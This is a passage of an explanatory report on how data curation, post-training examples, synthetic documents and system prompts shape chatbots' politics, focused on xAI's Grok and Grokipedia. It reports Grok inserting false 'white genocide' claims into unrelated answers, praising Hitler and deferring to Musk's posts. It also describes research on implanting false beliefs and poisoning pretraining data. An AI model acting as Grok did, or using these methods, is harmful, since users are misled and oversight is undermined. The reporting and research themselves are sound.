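The model therefore trains on six A articles for every B article. With seven repetitions, the maximum for OLMo, the ratio would be 21 to 1, or about 95% A. A curator who wanted this result could get it with settings that look purely technical. But the model's answers need not shift by the same amount, because each repetition of a document beyond the first handful adds less, and an answer can mention both frames regardless of their shares in the data.

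The real collections look less alarming than the example. Ceron and colleagues describe RefinedWeb and the Pile as the least curated of their four pretraining collections, and those two had the larger left-leaning majorities. On policy issues, all four leaned in the same direction, differing only in how strongly. The more curated collections were therefore less imbalanced, but filtering may not be the reason, because the collections also differ in age and in the sites they cover.

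### Post-training examples

Post-training uses far less text than pretraining, so it is much cheaper to change. It often begins with supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate example answers. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the same four base models (models that have had only pretraining) on two popular sets of examples. One set was WildChat, the collection of real ChatGPT conversations, and the other was Alpaca, a set of machine-written exercises. The researchers then asked the models 550 questions on 11 topics, such as whether a country should stop immigration, and had GPT-4o rate each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed.

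Training on WildChat raised the smaller Llama model's probability of giving a neutral answer about immigration by 38 percentage points. Training on Alpaca hardly changed that probability but raised support for immigration by 15 points. The examples in the datasets explain much of the difference. Across topics, about 72% of the relevant WildChat texts were neutral, while 67% of the Alpaca texts were supportive. The main purpose of both datasets is to improve how models follow instructions, so a developer who picks one for convenience can unintentionally change a chatbot's politics.

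Developers often follow this with training on pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer. Two standard sets of pairs changed the models' stances very little, because the answers in each pair usually differed in style rather than opinion. Bhatia and colleagues then built 9,453 pairs in which one answer supported a position and the other opposed it. When they marked the supportive answers as preferred, one common training method raised the same Llama model's support for immigration by 53 points. When they swapped the labels, the model moved only part of the way toward opposition. Another method left its stance almost unchanged in both cases, because it penalises changes from the starting model. The experiment shows that developers can shift a model's stance with slanted examples, but that such examples don't guarantee a shift.

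According to Li and colleagues' summary, Chen and colleagues (2024) found that even a small number of ideologically biased example answers can shift a model's positions, and that the effect spreads across topics.

### Documents written to teach a belief

Developers who cannot find enough text of some kind routinely have another model write it. By the categories in *Olmo 3*, more than half of the text in the last part of pretraining is synthetic, meaning that a model wrote or rewrote it. Most of it teaches mathematics, programming and reasoning, but some consists of quiz questions that GPT-4o mini wrote from discussions on selected Reddit forums. For these questions, the developer chooses both the forums and the model that turns what people said there into questions.

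The same technique can teach a model something false. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) wrote a detailed description of a world in which a false claim was true, such as that cakes bake at 450°F rather than 350°F. The description gave background and reasons that supported the claim. A language model turned it into about 40,000 documents, including news articles, academic papers and textbook passages. The researchers mixed these with an equal number of ordinary web pages and trained Llama 3.3 70B on them.

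The researchers tested 24 false claims this way, one at a time. The retrained models used most of the claims in related tasks, such as writing software for a smart oven. The models usually kept to a claim even when the researchers told them they had learned something false, or when a second AI model argued against it for four turns. Training on varied documents worked better than training on paraphrases of the same text. Claims that plainly contradict basic knowledge, such as a wrong law of gravity, were much easier to dislodge.

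Putting the same claim into a system prompt appeared to work, but the model often abandoned it under pressure. A follow-up, *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026), trained models to adopt whatever facts the prompt supplied. This worked better than ordinary prompting, but in long conversations the models still abandoned these claims more easily than claims taught through documents.

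These experiments concerned facts rather than political opinions, and the researchers ran them to learn how to control and test models. The experiments probably understate how easily the method could teach a frame, because the claims that failed were the implausible ones, and a frame built from true statements contradicts nothing the model has learned. This is an inference that none of the 24 claims tested.

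### How far the data decide the slant

Ceron and colleagues compared the stances in the training data with those in the models' answers on eight policy issues, including migration, welfare and the environment. GPT-5.4 mini judged whether each training document supported or opposed a policy. The score is the number of supporting documents minus the number of opposing ones, divided by the sum of the two. If 300 documents favour stricter environmental rules and 100 oppose them, the score is (300 − 100) ÷ 400 = 0.5.

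The test of the models used 239 statements from European voting-advice websites, such as a proposal for free childcare. Each statement came in six wordings and twelve prompt formats, with 30 answers to each combination, or 2,160 per statement.

The two sets of scores matched closely, with an average correlation of 0.88, where 1 would be a perfect match. For OLMo 3, the correlation was 0.92 between the main pretraining data and the base model, and 0.96 between the example answers and the model fine-tuned on them. Pythia's correlation was lower, at 0.66, but it gave so many unusable answers that this result could be due to chance. The data and most of the models' answers leaned towards welfare, environmental protection and minority rights, and against free-market policies and limits on migration.

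Ceron and colleagues warn that this does not prove the data caused the answers. Each correlation rests on just eight points, one per issue. The collections also resemble each other so closely that OLMo's answers would match data it wasn't trained on. Its base model correlates at 0.92 with Dolma 3, and Dolma 3 correlates at 0.95 with the Pile. Those two figures mathematically guarantee that OLMo's answers correlate with the Pile at 0.76 or more, although the researchers picked these collections because they do not overlap. The match therefore fits the view that models absorb the general leanings of English web text, but it can't isolate the effect of one curator's decisions.

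Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) put more weight on post-training. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, they asked three base models and the chat versions built from them questions from two large surveys of American voters. The base models mostly scored near the political centre, while the chat versions scored close to the average strong Democrat. The largest shift was 3.4 points, on a scale where strong Democrats and strong Republicans are about seven points apart. The researchers conclude that post-training introduces the slant or greatly amplifies it.

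The two results conflict less than they seem to. A correlation compares the pattern of stances across issues and ignores their strength, so it would stay the same if post-training doubled the strength of every stance. OLMo's base model already leaned the same way as the finished one, but often more weakly. Base models also answer erratically, so their answers average out near the centre. Erratic answering is unlikely to fully explain the three models' results, because the models mostly gave the same answers when the researchers reversed the order of the options.

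Post-training can also undo a slant. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) found that tiny amounts of added text made small base models favour one company over its rival, but that ordinary fine-tuning undid most of the effect in the larger of these models. It is less clear whether post-training removes a slant or only hides it. *The Neutral Mask* (2026), which compared a Llama model's internal activity before and after post-training, argues that the training hides partisan patterns but leaves them intact.

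So a developer can't infer a chatbot's politics from its pretraining data alone. But the example answers are also training data that someone chose. If choosing them counts as source selection, then source selection strongly influences slant, and the small collections used late in training may matter more per document than the huge ones used early.

Training on an unfiltered crawl of the web is also a choice of sources. Such a crawl favours people who publish a lot, in widely used languages, on sites that allow crawlers, and it includes duplicate copies of the same text. Giving left and right equal shares of the data would require someone to decide where the political centre lies, and in which country. Ceron and colleagues do not recommend this, partly because giving every opinion equal room could mean including defences of Nazism. They ask developers to document what their training data contain,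 which some governments have started to require by law.

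## Grok: an owner changes a chatbot's instructions

Elon Musk has said publicly that he wants different political answers from Grok, his company xAI's chatbot, whereas nobody is known to have wanted the slant that Chinese state news or a web crawl gives a model. Grok has its own app and also replies publicly on Musk's social network X when users tag it in a thread. In 2025 xAI changed Grok's political answers several times, mostly through the system prompt.

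xAI's stated aims are "political neutrality" and a "maximally truth-seeking" AI. Musk complains that chatbots, including his own, repeat what he calls legacy media and come out "woke". There is some support for this. Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, cites an audit in which 25 of 26 models landed in the left-libertarian quarter of a popular political questionnaire. Another audit cited there found a leftward lean in most models' questionnaire answers, but moderate choices when the same models voted on 48 Swiss referendums. Grok also did rely on established sources. Columbia Journalism Review described a test by Marina Adami of the Reuters Institute, who asked Grok-2 about the German elections. Most of the sources it cited were official websites or mainstream, nonpartisan news organisations, and Adami found the answers balanced on the whole. A chatbot can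 repeat the mainstream press and still be right, so the complaint has to be judged claim by claim.

### Two changes that xAI called unauthorised

In February 2025, users of X found an instruction in Grok's system prompt to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". This is a clear example of source selection, because the instruction removed the evidence for one answer before the model wrote anything. It did not require the model to state anything false.

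The instruction to ignore sources also worked badly. Such an instruction does not erase what a model learned in training. Euronews (2025) described an archived conversation in which a user asked Grok to name the biggest spreader of disinformation on X and to share its instructions. Grok replied that it lacked the data to name one definitively, but it called Musk "a notable contender" and revealed the instruction.

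xAI's co-founder Igor Babuschkin blamed an employee who had changed the prompt without asking anyone. According to Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, Babuschkin said that the employee had come from OpenAI and had not "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet", that Musk "was not involved at any point", and that xAI reversed the change once people pointed it out. Euronews confirmed the reversal, but the rest is the company's own account. Even if it is correct, one person was able to change which sources Grok used, for all its users, without approval.

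Three months later, it happened again. For a few hours on 14 May, Grok kept bringing up "white genocide", the false claim that white South Africans are the victims of a genocide. In one example from 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025), a baseball podcast asked about a player's statistics, and Grok answered the question and then went on about attacks on white farmers. xAI said that an unauthorised change to the prompt had "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic". Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reported that the company admitted the change had bypassed its review process. xAI did not say who was responsible, but according to IT-Online it promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, so that the public could review every change.

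### The plan to rewrite "the entire corpus of human knowledge"

In June 2025, Grok told a user that right-wing violence in the United States "tends to be more deadly". The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* points out that several studies support that claim, but Musk accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" and promised a fix. He then announced that xAI would use its next model to rewrite "the entire corpus of human knowledge, adding missing information and deleting errors", and retrain Grok on the result. His reason was that models trained on uncorrected data contained "far too much garbage".

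Musk also asked users of X for "divisive facts", by which he meant things that were politically incorrect but true. The suggestions included Holocaust denial, according to Axios' *Elon Musk wants to put his thumb on the AI scale* (2025). Rumman Chowdhury, an AI researcher whom Musk had fired from Twitter, told Axios that changing the training data would be "fairly expensive" but that she wouldn't put it past xAI to try. She added that other companies were having similar conversations and that Musk had just said it publicly.

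Training on text that models have rewritten is ordinary. OLMo's developers did it too, and experiments by Slocum and colleagues suggest that such text can instil even false claims in a model. The difficulty is deciding what counts as an error. The model making the corrections was itself trained on the same "garbage", so its corrections on disputed questions would depend on that training and on xAI's instructions. Whoever wrote those instructions could decide how all later answers treat a disputed question, and a system prompt would not show that decision.

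It is unclear whether xAI carried out the plan. In September 2025, Musk said Grok was already examining Wikipedia pages, books and websites, deciding what was true, partly true, false or missing, and writing corrected versions. TelecomLive's *Grok can rewrite Wikipedia to remove falsehoods and add missing context* presented this as a way of cleaning training data, while Fortune (2025) connected it with Grokipedia, the online encyclopedia that xAI launched that October. There is no public evidence of how much rewritten text, if any, went into training a Grok model. Free Press Journal's *Elon Musk Tells SpaceX Staff Grok Will Be Trained On Their Work* (2026) reported that in August 2026 Musk told employees of SpaceX, his rocket company, that Grok would learn from their internal data, which would add a new source of text rather than correct the old ones.

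Later versions of Grok behave differently. Timoneda ran 7,500 conversations with six AI systems, in which scripted users revealed their politics through small talk before asking a question. On abortion, Grok 3 adapted its answers to both liberals and conservatives. Grok 4.3 did so only for conservatives and gave liberals centrist answers. Grok's average position stayed the same, so a single bias score would not have shown the change. Rewritten training data could have caused this, but so could new ratings in post-training or a different prompt.

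### July 2025

Around 6 July, xAI added two lines to Grok's prompt, instructing the model to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased" and not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims if they were well substantiated. *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) noted that an earlier prompt had only warned against deferring automatically to mainstream authority or media. Neither new line names a party, but users soon shared an answer in which Grok, citing the conservative Heritage Foundation, called electing more Democrats "detrimental".

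Within days Grok was also praising Adolf Hitler and calling itself "MechaHitler". The Decoder attributes this to the "politically incorrect" line. xAI instead blamed outdated instructions to be "maximally based" (slang for being true to oneself, popular on the far right), not to fear offending the politically correct, and to mimic the tone of users' posts. Techdirt's *Twitter Is Dead, X Is Elon’s Personal Propaganda Platform* (2025) quotes the New York Times's summary of xAI's explanation. On xAI's account, Grok was copying antisemitism from people on X. Outsiders could not check this against the published prompts. As the programmer Simon Willison pointed out in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, some of the text xAI blamed had never appeared there.

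That same week, users discovered that the new Grok 4 sometimes searched X for Musk's posts before giving its opinion on a controversy. Willison (2025), in *Grok*, reproduced this on the first attempt by asking for a one-word answer on whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. Grok searched for Musk's statements on the subject and answered "Israel". In another user's test, it searched for its own earlier statements and answered "Palestine". When Willison asked instead whom "one" should support, Grok returned a long comparison of arguments.

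Techdirt called the searches deliberate deception. Willison thought they were probably unintended, and the evidence favours that view. The prompt did not mention Musk, and it instructed Grok to look for sources representing all sides of a controversy. Willison guessed that the model had no opinion of its own, "knew" that Musk owned the company that built it, and so searched for Musk's opinion. xAI gave much the same explanation on 15 July. It added a line to the prompt, which Willison (2025) reproduced, requiring answers to come from "independent analysis" and not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. In AFP's tests, Grok consulted Musk's views on some questions but not most.

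### How precisely a prompt steers

In September 2025, the New York Times published an attempt to measure the effect of these edits. Its reporters took 41 political questions from NORC, a survey organisation at the University of Chicago, and put them to Grok through its API, the interface programmers use. They repeated the questions with different system prompts that xAI had used that year, which let them reconstruct how Grok would have answered on a given date.

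By the 11 July version, more than half of the 41 answers had moved to the right, especially on government and the economy. About a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination, according to the Times, as quoted by FlowingData. Some of this movement may be chance, because a chatbot's answers vary even under the same prompt, but the examples include real reversals. Asked whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016, the May version declined to answer without "neutral statistics", while the July version named the left.

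The Times also tested a version of Grok for businesses that runs without xAI's editorial instructions. Its answers were much more neutral and resembled those of ChatGPT and Gemini. This is good evidence that the public Grok's slant in mid-2025 came mainly from xAI's instructions, which most users of X never saw.

One set of instructions could move answers in both directions because its effect may vary by subject. The phrase "politically incorrect" does not specify subjects or conclusions, so its effect on a question about taxes depends on what the model has learned to associate with the phrase and with taxes. The associations may differ for abortion. Similarly, an instruction to distrust the media removes one authority without replacing it, which may leave the model closer to the views it acquired in training. The Times's results fit this explanation but do not prove it.

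More specific instructions have a different weakness, which is that Grok can apply them to unrelated subjects. The May change concerned a single topic, but Grok applied it to baseball. Individual answers are easy to replace. According to Here & Now's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025), Musk said he would "fix that by morning" after Grok named "misinformation and disinformation" as the greatest threat to Western civilisation. The new answer was "low fertility rates", one of Musk's own concerns. Changing Grok's whole political outlook without side effects is much harder. Techdirt reports that Musk complained that when he tried to make Grok less "woke", it too easily became "mechahitler".

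### Grok and the Swedish election of 2026

A year later, researchers led by Chalmers University of Technology in Gothenburg compared Grok with five rivals before Sweden's parliamentary election. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2026) used 107 policy proposals, most of them from websites that match voters with parties. The researchers combined each proposal with 77 writing tasks, such as speeches, letters and opinion pieces, and three wordings (neutral, in favour and against). That made 24,717 prompts per model and 148,302 in all.

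Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, sorted the texts into five classes, from those that gave only arguments for the proposal (+2) through balanced ones (0) to those that gave only arguments against it (−2). A model's position on an issue is the average over its texts, leaving out refusals. On introducing a third legal gender, for example, Grok wrote 11 texts that were wholly in favour, 1 mostly in favour, 25 balanced, 17 mostly against and 20 wholly against:

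(2 × 11 + 1 − 17 − 2 × 20) ÷ 74 = −34 ÷ 74 ≈ −0.46

The neutral prompts produced the clearest differences on migration, crime and gender:

| Proposal | Grok 4.3 | Average of the other five |
|---|---|---|
| Make health and school staff report undocumented migrants | +1.22 | −0.03 |
| Allow the deportation of people with dual citizenship | +1.55 | +0.68 |
| Ban burqas and niqabs in public | +1.36 | +0.54 |
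| Allow prison sentences for children | +1.40 | +0.63 |
| Repeal the Gender Recognition Act | +1.92 | +0.79 |
| Introduce a third legal gender | −0.46 | +0.83 |

Some of this gap may reflect style. Even the "neutral" prompts could ask for an essay on why Sweden should do something, and no model wrote mostly opposing texts on any of the 107 proposals. Grok was the most one-sided of the six models. Most of its texts were wholly supportive on 50 proposals, compared with 2 for GPT. That habit alone would raise its score on both right-wing and left-wing proposals. It cannot explain Grok's answers on a third legal gender, which leaned against the proposal. But the centre-left Social Democrats also completely opposed that proposal, so Grok's position was hardly extreme by Swedish standards.

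The university announced the results under the title *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026), with Grok as the exception. But Grok was also in the middle when measured by overall distance from the parties, equally close to the Social Democrats and the centre-right Moderates. It stood out because it was farther from the Left Party and closer to the nationalist Sweden Democrats than any other model. The differences between each model's distances to the various parties were not statistically significant. The researchers had also not yet completed a human check of a sample of Gemini's classifications.

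Moa Johansson, one of the researchers, said that Musk wants the model to be more in line with his own views and that more of those values appear in Grok's texts. The study supports her second claim on several issues, but it did not test what caused the difference. The team reached all six models through OpenRouter, a service that passes programmers' requests on to them, so the prompt that xAI uses on X probably played no part. If so, some of Grok's slant now appears even without that prompt. In 2025, the version without editorial instructions had looked fairly neutral to the Times, but the two tests used different questions, languages and tasks, so a change in the model since then is only a possibility.

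Models in the study also usually followed instructions that named both the issue and the side. When asked to argue against a proposal, they did so in 97% to 99% of the texts, and when asked to support one, they did so in 83% to 93%. These instructions were in user messages, but the results suggest that the trouble with xAI's prompts was more that they were vague than that the model couldn't take a side.

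### Why people noticed

xAI made its changes unusually easy to find. In February, Grok would show its system prompt to anyone who asked, and Babuschkin defended this openness as the reason the problem came to light. After May, the prompts were on GitHub, where journalists could compare versions and the Times could replay them. Grok's answers on X were public too, so thousands of people could see the same odd reply and ask about it. And the shifts were abrupt. Users do not need statistics to notice a lecture on South Africa under a question about baseball.

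Subtler changes are harder to detect. The Decoder's *Elon Musk wants to rewrite "the entire corpus of human knowledge"* reported that from April 2025, Grok no longer gave a direct answer about who spread the most disinformation on X. Instead, it presented misinformation as a matter of opinions that differ from the "mainstream narrative". A user who saw only the new framing would have had little reason to suspect that Grok had answered differently before. The Decoder also warned that xAI could alter answers on its servers without changing the published prompt.

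*Don't Change My View* (Kröger and Barkett, 2025) adapts a statistical test that can detect some hidden changes to a chatbot. An auditor asks the chatbot the same general questions several times on each of two dates. Software turns each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, averages the lists for each date and measures how far apart the two averages are. It then shuffles the answers between the dates at random many times. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles produce averages at least as far apart as the real ones, the test reports a change.

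In one experiment, the researchers gave models prompts that made them believe a conspiracy theory but told them not to mention it, and asked only general political questions. The test distinguished changed from unchanged prompts in 98% to 100% of cases. With Grok 4's real system prompt, it was right in all 50 cases. The test does not show which way the answers shifted or whether anyone intended the shift. It also needs answers from before the change, so it would miss a slant that a chatbot had since its release.

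## Grokipedia: an encyclopedia written by a chatbot

On 27 October 2025, xAI launched Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia that Grok writes. It opened with about 885,000 articles and had more than six million by mid-January 2026, according to EDMO, a European network of researchers and fact-checkers. Musk offered it as an alternative to Wikipedia, which he had called an "extension of legacy media propaganda". So he openly wanted a different account of the world, but it is less clear what xAI told Grok to change, because outsiders cannot see most of the process.

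### How articles are written and changed

Almost a million people a year edit Wikipedia. Anyone can change most pages directly, every earlier version stays public, and editors argue about disputed wording on open discussion pages. Musk said that, for Grokipedia, programmers told Grok to go through the million most popular Wikipedia articles and "add, modify, and delete" (Adair, 2026, *Elon Musk’s Grokipedia is littered with mistakes*). Wikipedia's licence permits such copying if the copier gives credit. Grokipedia's readers can only highlight a passage and suggest a change, which Grok accepts or rejects.

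Grok soon made most of the edit suggestions too. CJR's *Grok Is Now Editing Itself* (2026) reports an analysis by Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism, which found that Grok's suggestions surged in December 2025 and eventually exceeded three-quarters of the total. Grok accepted about two-thirds of its own suggestions and 70% of those from people. Grok's review is a weak safeguard, since a false belief that leads the model to suggest an edit can also lead it to approve one. On 31 January 2026, Grok suggested adding to Musk's article that the files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein had never mentioned Musk, although a batch released the day before had mentioned him several times.

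DiResta and Robertson (2026), in *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone*, examined 34,519 pages with suggested edits and found practically no review decisions after 24 April. About 13,000 suggestions were waiting, including some that simply noted SpaceX had gone public in June. The log of earlier decisions was also unreliable. After an apparent mass rewrite in March, it listed many accepted suggestions as rejected, in several cases even though the article contained the suggested text. According to Adair, updates resumed in late September.

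### Copied text and weaker sources

The broadest comparison with Wikipedia dates from Grokipedia's first days. In *What did Elon change?*, Triedman and Mantzarlis (2025) downloaded 883,858 Grokipedia articles, nearly all of those on the site, and matched them with the Wikipedia articles with the same titles. They split the articles into passages of 250 tokens and used a model to score how similar the passages were in meaning, where 1 meant identical text. Triedman is also a part-time contractor for Wikimedia Enterprise, which sells data services based on Wikipedia.

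Just over half (56%) of the Grokipedia articles carried a notice crediting Wikipedia, and these had an average similarity of 0.90. The others averaged 0.77, but some also contained text copied without credit. An article on an Indian power station even reproduced Wikipedia's grammatical error "Commissioned on 1996". Grok made the heaviest changes to Wikipedia's best articles and to articles on politics, history, society and people's lives.

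Grokipedia cited about twice as many sources as Wikipedia, but a smaller share of them were good ones by the ratings that Wikipedia's editors keep:

| Editors' rating of the source | Share of Wikipedia's citations | Share of Grokipedia's citations |
|---|---|---|
| Generally reliable | 12.7% | 7.7% |
| Generally unreliable | 2.9% | 5.4% |
| Blacklisted | 0.04% | 0.1% |

Using Wikipedia's own ratings favours Wikipedia, so Triedman and Mantzarlis repeated the comparison with scores that combine several outside ratings of news sites, and got a similar result. Neither set of ratings covers most of the citations. Academic sources made up 19 of Grokipedia's 100 most-cited websites, compared with 2 of Wikipedia's. Grokipedia also cited the neo-Nazi forum Stormfront 42 times and the conspiracy site InfoWars 34 times, while Wikipedia cited neither.

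The gap was wider on subjects that Wikipedia lists as controversial. DiResta's *Source Wars and Bespoke Realities* quotes Mantzarlis's finding that almost 22% of Grokipedia's articles on these subjects cited at least one blacklisted source, compared with 2% of Wikipedia's. Longer articles with more citations have more chances to include a blacklisted source, but that probably does not explain a tenfold difference.

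The extra sources did not prevent errors. Adair, a journalism professor who founded the fact-checking site PolitiFact, found 32 mistakes in Grokipedia's 5,600-word article about him and none in Wikipedia's 700-word one. A second Grokipedia article merged him with a baseball player of the same name. He still thinks Wikipedia could learn from Grokipedia, because Grok found details that Wikipedia lacked and can add balance. Wikipedia's article about him, for instance, contained no criticism of his work.

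### Keir Starmer in two encyclopedias

Triedman and Mantzarlis quoted passages from both articles on Keir Starmer, who was then Britain's prime minister and had earlier headed the prosecution service of England and Wales.

| Subject | Wikipedia | Grokipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Head of prosecutions, 2008 to 2013 | The post and the dates | The same, plus reforms he oversaw, and criticism of low prosecution rates for child sexual exploitation and of decisions not to bring charges, as in the case of Jimmy Savile |
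| The 2024 election | A "landslide victory" | A "parliamentary landslide" (412 seats), won "despite a modest 33.7% vote share", with a note that no majority government since 1832 had received a smaller one |

Most of Grokipedia's additions are facts, and one of them, the reforms, is to Starmer's credit. The others make him look worse. Readers of Wikipedia learn that he held an important post and then won a large victory, while readers of Grokipedia get the impression that he failed to pursue sex offenders and won with little support. The words "despite" and "modest" present his vote share as a weakness. Readers could also conclude that Starmer personally decided not to charge Savile, a television presenter and serial abuser, although the text makes a weaker claim. Musk had himself attacked Starmer over the prosecutions.

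For members of the British Parliament and the US Congress as a group, Grokipedia also cited a lower share of high-quality sources than Wikipedia and a higher share of low-quality ones. In one case, the article on Guy Verhofstadt, a former Belgian prime minister, mentions near the beginning a food contamination scandal that overshadowed his time in office. Its source is a conversation on X in which a user had asked Grok to "dig up some dirt" on him.

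Triedman and Mantzarlis chose Starmer's article because it differed so much from Wikipedia's, so it is not typical. *Wikipedia and Grokipedia* (Hadad, Loru and colleagues, 2026) compared the introductions of 395 pairs of articles and found that in US politics, Grokipedia's contained more praise than Wikipedia's and emphasized controversy less. The changes concerned particular people and kept the structure of Wikipedia's account.

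### Which way Grokipedia leans

*Is Grokipedia Right-Leaning?* (Eibl, Coppolillo and colleagues, 2026) compared Grokipedia and Wikipedia articles on abortion, cannabis, climate change, gender identity, gun control and immigration. A classifier trained on newspaper articles scored each sentence from 0 (left) to 1 (right). Most articles in both encyclopedias scored left of the middle. Grokipedia scored to the right of Wikipedia on all six subjects, and its articles on cannabis and gun control scored about 0.6. Grokipedia also tended to put right-leaning sentences nearer the top of an article, where people are more likely to read them.

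Six pairs of articles is a very small sample, and a left-leaning score does not prove bias. For example, one Wikipedia sentence that the classifier labelled left-leaning reports a 2017 study in which waiting periods for buying guns reduced gun homicides by roughly 17%. This is a research finding that left-leaning newspapers are presumably more eager to print.

Trinity College Dublin's *Grokipedia selectively drawing on more right-leaning news sources, new study* (2026) summarises a much larger study, which compared the political leanings of the sources in almost 18,000 articles, chosen from the most-edited ones on Wikipedia. Both encyclopedias drew mostly on left-leaning news outlets. Grokipedia's sources were further to the right than Wikipedia's in articles on religion, history, literature and art, but not overall.

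In *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia*, Vlahos, Bied and De Bie (2026) asked whether articles were fair to the people they described. They collected 1,394 pairs of articles on government ministers from around the world and had four AI models, including Grok, rate each article from −2 (strongly biased against the person) to +2 (strongly biased in favour). Experts had already scored the ministers' parties on nine political dimensions.

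On average, the judges rated 39% of Grokipedia's articles and 29.7% of Wikipedia's as biased, usually in the minister's favour. All four rated Grokipedia as less neutral, though the difference was small in Grok's ratings. The amount of bias they found varied widely, with Claude rating 25% of all articles as neutral and DeepSeek 86.9%. Nobody checked their ratings against human ratings. Grokipedia was more favourable to ministers from economically right-wing parties and less favourable to those from parties that support equality for gay and transgender people. Wikipedia slightly favoured ministers from parties that support such equality. Party politics explained 22% of the variation in Grokipedia's ratings and 6% in Wikipedia's.

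Koch and Posztos (2026), in *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum*, describe a different pattern. They used a classifier to estimate, for each sentence in American politicians' biographies, the probability that its writer supported conservatives and the probability that its writer supported liberals. A biography's score was the first probability minus the second, averaged over its sentences. In February 2026, 89% of Republicans had a more conservative-sounding biography on Grokipedia than on Wikipedia. For Democrats the figure was 53%, and their average score hardly differed between the two sites. The pattern was the same in November.

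For 1,022 politicians, the researchers could compare the biographies with a standard score based on votes in Congress, which runs from about −1 (most liberal) to +1 (most conservative). The difference between the two encyclopedias followed a straight line:

shift to the right = 0.067 + 0.227 × voting score

A conservative with a score of 0.5 moves 0.18 to the right, and a liberal with a score of −0.5 moves 0.05 to the left. Koch and Posztos conclude that Grokipedia stretches the spectrum and does not favour a party. But by their formula the stretch is uneven, since a politician who scores 0 also moves to the right.

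The classifier can be very sensitive to a few words. Wikipedia reports neutrally that Ohio's governor, Mike DeWine, signed a law against abortion, while Grokipedia's sentence begins "A longstanding pro-life advocate". The estimated probability that the author supports conservatives is almost 0 for Wikipedia's sentence and almost 1 for Grokipedia's. But DeWine does oppose abortion, and the classifier cannot tell a text that describes a politician's views from one that shares them. Grok may write about politicians in the language of their supporters, which would widen the spectrum without any instruction to do so.

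These studies all find that Grokipedia is to the right of Wikipedia on many political subjects, by a modest distance on average. They don't establish that Musk or xAI asked for this particular tilt. Koch and Posztos tested whether Grokipedia favoured Republicans whose races had attracted money from Musk's political action committee. The entries on these Republicans moved about as far right as entries on Republicans in similar races without the money, although the two groups had only 27 and 31 members.

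### Is Wikipedia a fair baseline?

All these comparisons measure how far Grokipedia departs from Wikipedia, which Musk argues is itself biased. Larry Sanger, who co-founded Wikipedia and became one of its best-known critics, calls its outlook "globalist, academic, secular, progressive". He especially objects to its source ratings, under which editors accept CNN and the Washington Post but avoid conservative outlets such as The Federalist. If those ratings are partisan, a study that uses them to count "unreliable" citations is partisan too.

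Evidence supports some of this. Research cited in *How Similar Are Grokipedia and Wikipedia?* (Yasseri and Mohammadi, 2025) found that Wikipedia's articles on US politics leaned left at first, but less so as they matured. DW quotes a report from the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, that found more negative sentiment attached to right-leaning terms than to left-leaning ones. This difference is not necessarily unfair, because the people and events may differ too. However, the audit of government ministers also found that Wikipedia's coverage was more favorable to social liberals.

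Wikipedia's defenders mostly reply that its bias is visible and that people can correct it. DiResta saw the difference when her own Grokipedia article falsely claimed that her research team had censored 22 million tweets. She reported the error to the chatbot, and the correction took about two weeks. On Wikipedia she could have argued her case in public with human editors and appealed. Koch and Posztos cite research that gives this defence some support, which found less bias in Wikipedia articles that editors had revised more often. The defence answers Sanger's complaint about sources less well, because critics who may not cite an outlet cannot use its reporting to win the argument.

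Even if Wikipedia is slanted, a chatbot's rewrite may be no less so. Before the launch, Yasseri (2025), in *Grokipedia*, granted that Wikipedia was biased but expected the AI version to be "the same at best". Sanger, in *Grokipedia*, traced several errors in the new encyclopedia to bad sources that Grok had used uncritically.

### How Grokipedia reaches other chatbots

Grokipedia had an estimated 6.7 million visits in June 2026, which is few for an encyclopedia. Its text can reach many more people through other chatbots, and possibly through future models trained on it. The fear is a loop in which Grok's output enters Grokipedia, other chatbots repeat it, later models learn from it, and those models write new reference articles.

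Researchers have observed the early steps. Triedman and Mantzarlis found 1,050 citations in Grokipedia to conversations with Grok, including the one about Verhofstadt. A user can therefore prompt Grok to make a claim, and Grok may later cite that conversation in an encyclopedia article. Other companies' products cite Grokipedia too. DiResta and Robertson report that a March 2026 count by Ahrefs, a firm that analyses search traffic, found about 356,000 citations of Grokipedia in AI answers, mostly from ChatGPT and Google's AI Mode. Wikipedia had roughly 25 million, or 70 times as many. The count does not show how many of the cited passages were wrong or slanted, or whether they changed the answers.

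The later steps are still hypothetical. In a Lawfare discussion, DiResta treated whether Grokipedia would enter training data as an open question, and none of these studies traced its text into a trained model. It could easily happen, because developers routinely train on encyclopedias, Triedman and Mantzarlis have put almost the whole first version online for researchers to download, and Musk has announced plans to train Grok on rewritten knowledge. Chinese state news has influenced chatbots this way, which shows that text can do so but not that Grokipedia has.

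If a developer included Grokipedia in its training data, the usual removal of duplicates could increase the influence of Grokipedia's slant. The software would tend to delete articles that closely match Wikipedia's and keep the ones Grok had rewritten, which are more often about politics. But Grokipedia is far easier to leave out than scripted Chinese news because it sits on a single website, though blocking that site would not remove passages that people or other chatbots had already copied elsewhere.

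## Choosing sources at the moment of answering

ChatGPT can cite Grokipedia even if OpenAI has never trained a model on it, because a chatbot with web search gathers pages afresh for each question. Different parties can influence each step of the search:

| Step | What happens | Who can affect it |
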